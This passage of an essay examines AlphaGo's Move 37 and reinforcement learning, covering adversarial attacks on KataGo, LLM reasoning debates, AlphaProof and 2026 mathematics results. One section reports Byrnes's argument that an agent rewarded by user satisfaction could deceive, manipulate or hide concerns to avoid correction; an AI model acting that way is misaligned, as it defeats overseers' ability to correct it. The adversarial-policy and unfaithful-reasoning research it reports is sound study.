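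Silver told Fridman that a system must be able to correct its own errors, and that the way to remove delusions was more reinforcement learning. When a program expects to win and then loses, the loss exposes the mistake. His team had collected 100 positions that produced delusions, and he told Communications of the ACM that the fully trained AlphaZero judged every one correctly. When the team retrained AlphaZero from new random values, it fixed the same delusions in roughly the same order.

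That is impressive, but the team already knew about all 100 errors. The result doesn't show how many others remained in positions nobody had thought to check.

### Beating a superhuman program with bad Go

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such errors in KataGo, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat it. The adversary had access to how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but it could only make legal moves. KataGo's network stayed fixed during this training.

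The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while it was behind under the scoring rules in use. Wang and colleagues blocked that trick and trained another adversary, using about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. This one lured KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring. Its results against the ordinary version of KataGo were as follows:

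| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it runs 4,096 simulations per move. With ten million, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost most games to the adversary. The adversary was a poor Go player that lost to human amateurs, and it beat KataGo only by exploiting a weakness that KataGo did not detect. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring. This misjudgment looks very much like one of AlphaGo's delusions.

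One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program online in more than 90% of their games, without computer help. He even won after giving it nine free moves. Other players have used the same method against several other leading programs.

These results contradict the stronger version of Silver's view, that enough self-play will find and fix a program's errors. Self-play can correct a mistake only if one side makes it and the other side punishes it. These rings rarely appeared when KataGo played itself, so it had few losses to learn from, and millions more games of the same kind might not have helped. Silver's prediction that each new version would beat the last 100–0 could still come true, because two programs with the same weakness can differ greatly in strength.

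Reinforcement learning did help once KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary's win rate fell steadily, and it lost all 50 games against one later version that used just 32 simulations per move. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same network with 4,096 simulations per move, using a slightly different form of the attack. The adversary needed more computing power for each gain than before, and Wang and colleagues think that giving KataGo much more training of this kind might eventually make the computing power needed to exploit it prohibitive.

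Tseng and colleagues tested stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They tried a KataGo network with extra training on hand-picked positions, another trained over repeated rounds against new adversaries, and a third with a different design. Newly trained adversaries beat them in 91%, 81% and 78% of games respectively, mostly with new versions of the ring attack.

This limits what we can infer from Move 37 about the program that played it, but it doesn't make the move worse, since Lee was not building traps of this kind. A program can find good ideas that people have missed and still misjudge positions that an amateur would understand, even in a game with fixed rules, a clear result and millions of practice games.

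## Whether the lesson carries beyond games

Silver's fourth claim is that the process behind Move 37 can make discoveries in other fields. Go is an unusually favourable place to start. Dean describes it as a two-player game with deterministic rules and a single reward at the end, a win or a loss. A program that knows the rules can also simulate the game perfectly and replay it as often as its computers allow. Few fields offer all of this:

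| | Go | Mathematics with a proof checker | Developing a drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Fixed and known | Fixed and known | Biology that people only partly understand |
| What the learner sees | The whole board | Everything left to prove | A few measurements of each patient |
| Effect of an action | Exact and immediate | Exact and immediate | Uncertain and slow to appear |
| Cost of an attempt | A little computing time | Seconds to days of computing time | Years of work and a lot of money |
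| Reward | Win or loss | A valid proof or none | Benefits weighed against side effects |

Fast repetition matters most when improvements are small. In the earlier example, it took 10,000 games with each move to clearly tell a 60% chance of winning from a 55% chance. AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games a second in training, so it could play those 20,000 games in about 18 minutes. Researchers comparing two drugs with success rates of 60% and 55% would need as many patients, but they may have to follow each one for months. Silver and Sutton accept that drug trials can't happen overnight, and suggest that such delays may naturally limit how fast AI improves itself.

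Silver and Richard Sutton's "Welcome to the Era of Experience" also concedes that the agents of the simulation era "did not leap the gap" to reality, meaning open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards. Reinforcement learning had worked outside board games by then, producing strong poker programs, which can't see their opponents' cards, a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube, and a system for cooling data centres. So a learner doesn't need to see everything, but people had given each of these systems a clear measure of success.

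Langford, a researcher at Microsoft, pointed out in *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI* that random playouts were known to work unusually well in Go, and wondered whether AlphaGo's approach would extend to games where they didn't. That doubt has not lasted, because AlphaZero mastered chess and shogi without playouts. Langford also thought that DeepMind's Atari system did badly on about a quarter of its games because it explored only small variations on what it already did. That problem is likely to be worse outside games, where most random variations on an experiment are useless.

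Even under ideal conditions, AlphaGo's training method can fail. *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* describes research showing that it fails on a whole category of games, including Nim. In Nim, players take turns removing matchsticks from one of several rows, and a player who cannot move loses. Perfect play needs only a short calculation, using a rule the mathematician Charles Bouton published in 1901. When the number of matches in each row is written in binary, the player to move is losing if every column has an even number of 1s, and winning otherwise. Rows of 1, 3, 5 and 7 are 001, 011, 101 and 111, which give counts of 2, 2 and 4, so the player to move is losing. With any single match removed, the player to move would be winning. Positions that look almost identical can therefore have opposite results, which gives a network little to generalise from.

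### Learning or search

Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's core authors, draws a different lesson from Move 37. In MIT Technology Review in autumn 2026, he argued that the move came from search, which overrode the policy network's intuition, and that LLMs have no comparable way of reasoning. 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises the article and the dispute that followed on X. Graepel concedes that LLMs do better, especially at mathematics and coding, when they write out intermediate steps before answering, but he regards this "chain of thought" as the same word prediction, extended.

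He complains that an LLM keeps no explicit record of what it believes and how confident it is, and that it doesn't separate what it knows from how it uses that knowledge. He also says it often makes up an explanation after reaching its answer by another route.

David Duvenaud, a professor at the University of Toronto, replied that all three are true of people, and asked whether he himself could reason by that standard. Graepel answered that people do reason badly unaided, but better with pen and paper, and better still when they follow the scientific method. Duvenaud said that in that case an LLM with similar tools could also reason, and asked whether Graepel planned to build one.

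According to *Metis Reasoning* (Constantin, 2026), Graepel has founded a company of the same name to build AI that records its beliefs, and its confidence in each one, where people can inspect them. A separate system would accept a new claim only when the evidence supported it. Graepel expects LLMs to help by proposing steps and using tools. The remaining disagreement is whether LLMs need a new architecture around them or just better tools and training, and Graepel has a commercial interest in the answer.

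His account of Move 37 is also incomplete. The search relied partly on the value network, which also makes fast, learned judgements. An intuition trained on the results of games therefore helped to override one trained on human moves. The move supports Graepel's view that search matters without weakening Silver's view that learning matters.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) offers better evidence for Graepel's complaint about made-up explanations. It describes a study in which researchers cut out half of a model's written reasoning and its performance barely suffered. This is a good reason to distrust an LLM's account of how it reached an answer. An unreliable account matters a great deal in medicine, where a mistake may not show until a patient has been harmed, but less when someone can check the answer itself, as in mathematics.

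### A new move and a new game

Hassabis sees Move 37 as a glimpse of creativity, but says true invention would require a system to invent a game as deep, elegant and worth studying as Go, rather than just a new strategy within it.

The difference matters because Silver describes creativity as trying something different and keeping it if it works, which requires a test of what works. Go provides that test for a move. A program designing games could measure some of what makes a game good. For example, it could play against itself in each candidate game to see whether the two sides were evenly matched and whether longer training kept producing stronger players. Elegance is harder to measure. The most convincing grounded reward would be whether people still wanted to play the game decades later, but that is far too slow for trial and error.

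The scientific work that Hassabis traces back to AlphaGo mostly answers questions that people had already posed, and not all of it supports Silver's claim about experience:

- AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins. It learned from structures that scientists had determined in laboratories, not from its own trial and error.
- AlphaEvolve, a coding agent, found a new way to multiply matrices, which Hassabis calls its own Move 37 moment. This is a closer match, because automatic tests score the programs it tries. But an LLM trained on human text proposes those programs.
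- DeepMind's "AI co-scientist" reached the same hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing. That is impressive, but matching a human idea isn't going beyond human knowledge.

In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins distinguishes between closed and open problems. He accepts that a computer working with fixed rules or clean data can make discoveries, including some that people could never make. His example of the limit is BACON, a 1980s program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. It found the pattern in data that already fitted the laws, whereas scientists must first decide what counts as data. Collins argues that they do this as a community, by inventing new language for problems nobody foresaw, and that AI can't make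 genuine scientific discoveries without taking part in that process.

Silver and Sutton would answer that future agents will gather their own data. They imagine one operating a telescope or controlling a robotic arm in a laboratory. This addresses the clean-data problem but not the need for shared language. Still, Collins's argument gives a condition for discovery without showing that an AI system could never meet that condition by working with scientists.

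Silver's argument about rewards implies that AI should advance fastest on problems with checkable answers, because those answers provide a grounded reward. If so, even spectacular success on such problems is weak evidence about problems whose answers can't be checked. Discoveries outside games also take longer to have an effect than a Go move does. A new drug, for example, still has to reach patients. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that slow-moving people and organisations will hold back AI's effects on society more than any limit on its capabilities.

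### Choosing the reward

For open-ended problems, Silver and Sutton propose the adjustable reward described earlier, which combines measurements to suit a user's goal and changes with the user's satisfaction. They apply it to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI system told to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources. They argue that, with an adjustable reward, signs of human concern would change the system's goal long before that happened. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for one another when they see someone exploiting them, but admit there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

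Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks this leaves the main difficulty unsolved. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he objects that a capable agent would have reason to interfere with the correction. If the reward depends on users' satisfaction, the agent can earn it by helping them, but also by deceiving them, manipulating them or taking control of the feedback. If signs of concern would lead people to change its reward, the agent gains by hiding whatever might concern them.

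A hypothetical fitness assistant might be rewarded partly for the number of steps its user takes. A weak agent might suggest attaching the step counter to a dog. The user would notice the problem and complain, and the reward would improve. A stronger agent might learn which problems the user never notices, and the user's reports of satisfaction would then reinforce those problems. AlphaGo could not gain reward this way, because it could not falsify the result of a game or persuade anyone that it had won a game it lost.

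Silver and Sutton's reply is reasonable for agents whose results people can judge, because it is often easier to tell whether a plan worked than whether it will work. But they want agents to find strategies that human raters would fail to appreciate, and people may be no better at spotting the hidden drawbacks of such strategies. Even if Byrnes is right, these agents could still make discoveries, but some of them might just be ways to get a reward without doing what anyone wanted.

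### Sutton's doubts about simulators

A good simulator could restore some of Go's advantages, and Silver plans to train Ineffable Intelligence's agents in simulations. Sutton, Silver's co-author, has become a prominent sceptic of such shortcuts. He and Khurram Javed, his former student and Oak Lab co-founder, argue in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating its approximations. They call synthetic data "a big mistake".

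This is a real difference in emphasis, but not necessarily a contradiction. The 2025 paper already warned that a fixed method of generating data would stop being useful as an agent improved, but it also suggested using a materials simulator to measure the strength of new designs. An agent could learn general skills in simulation and then continue learning in the world, which would be consistent with what both men have said.

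The two views conflict if Silver expects simulation alone to teach an agent new facts about the physical world. A Go simulator reproduces the game exactly, but a chemistry simulator is built on people's current understanding of chemistry. An agent might use it to work out consequences of that understanding that nobody had noticed, but it couldn't learn from the simulator that the underlying theory was wrong. Worse, it might find a reaction that works only because of an error in the program.

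### From Go to proofs

Mathematics largely avoids this difficulty. A proof checker applies exact rules, as a Go program does, and the theorems people prove with it are useful outside the computer. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that Silver worked on, uses such a checker and combines language models with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search. Hassabis calls it the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture.

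AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The statements still to be proved correspond to the board position, and each step in the proof is a move. Lean rejects invalid steps and, after a valid one, updates what is left to prove. AlphaProof searches through possible sequences of steps, and a complete proof counts as a win. Training then makes the steps from successful proofs more likely.

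According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated another 100 million by interacting with the proof checker. In 2024 AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a companion program for geometry, reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Google DeepMind said that people had translated the problems by hand into the formal language Lean and that some solutions took up to three days. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

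AlphaProof is good evidence that AlphaGo's methods work outside board games. It is weaker evidence that they can discover things people don't know, because the people who set Olympiad problems already know the answers. Like AlphaGo, it began with human examples and then learned much more from its own attempts.

### Open problems in mathematics

General-purpose models soon went further. Hassabis reports that an advanced version of Gemini, Google's LLM, used an approach inspired by AlphaGo to reach the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved ten major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

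Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, picks out two of them in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026). One was the first construction of a non-sofic group. A group is an abstract description of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it as closely as anyone likes. Until then, mathematicians had not known whether every group was sofic, and Gowers considered this one of the most important unsolved problems in group theory.

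The other result concerns Ramsey numbers. If every pair of points in a set is joined by a line and each line is given one of k colours, a large enough set must contain a triangle with all three sides the same colour. The Ramsey number R(3,3,...,3), with k threes, is the smallest number of points that guarantees such a triangle. It is 6 with two colours and 17 with three. OpenAI proved that this number grows faster than any exponential function of k. Gowers had not necessarily expected to see that problem solved in his lifetime.

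These results are stronger evidence than Move 37 that AI can go beyond human knowledge. They answered questions that experts had tried and failed to answer, and a proof's correctness, unlike a move's value, doesn't depend on how the rest of a game went. Gowers also says that LLMs can prove difficult statements as well as find counterexamples. In August he didn't think they were better than people at every part of mathematics, because if they were, their speed would have let them produce many more results. He expected that assessment to become outdated quickly.

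The results give more mixed support to Silver's view of how AI can surpass human knowledge. Gowers discusses these systems as LLMs, which means they started from human text, yet they still found things that no human had written down. This is strong evidence against the view that systems must begin without human data to surpass human knowledge.

Silver and Sutton's 2025 paper is easier to defend because they argued only that imitation alone was unlikely to be enough. They presented AlphaProof and DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on LLMs as early signs of the era of experience. If the 2026 models went past existing mathematics because they were trained on checkable problems, the results support the paper. But the proofs alone don't show how much of that ability came from reinforcement learning and how much from predicting text.

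### What reinforcement learning adds to an LLM

Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues tried to separate these contributions in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared LLMs before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, giving each model many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

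1 − (1 − p)^k

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had mostly made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, while narrowing the range of problems they could solve.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the original model has a 1% chance per attempt on each of two problems. Training raises this to 60% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. With a single attempt, the average success rate rises from 1% to 30%. With 256 attempts, the original model has a 92% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model almost certainly solves one and never solves the other.

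The main reply is that the training was too short and too narrow. Liu, Diao, Lu and colleagues (*ProRL*, 2025) trained a small LLM for more than 2,000 steps on a wider mix of tasks, with measures to stop it settling too early on a few approaches. The trained model solved some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. Both studies used models much weaker than those behind the 2026 proofs, so neither shows how much reinforcement learning contributed to those proofs.

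Move 37 also shows a limit of judging a model by whether any of its many attempts succeeds. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, 10,000 random picks from AlphaGo's policy network would include the move at least once about 63% of the time. By the standard Yue and colleagues use, the move was already within the network's reach, but the network alone could not determine whether it was worth playing.
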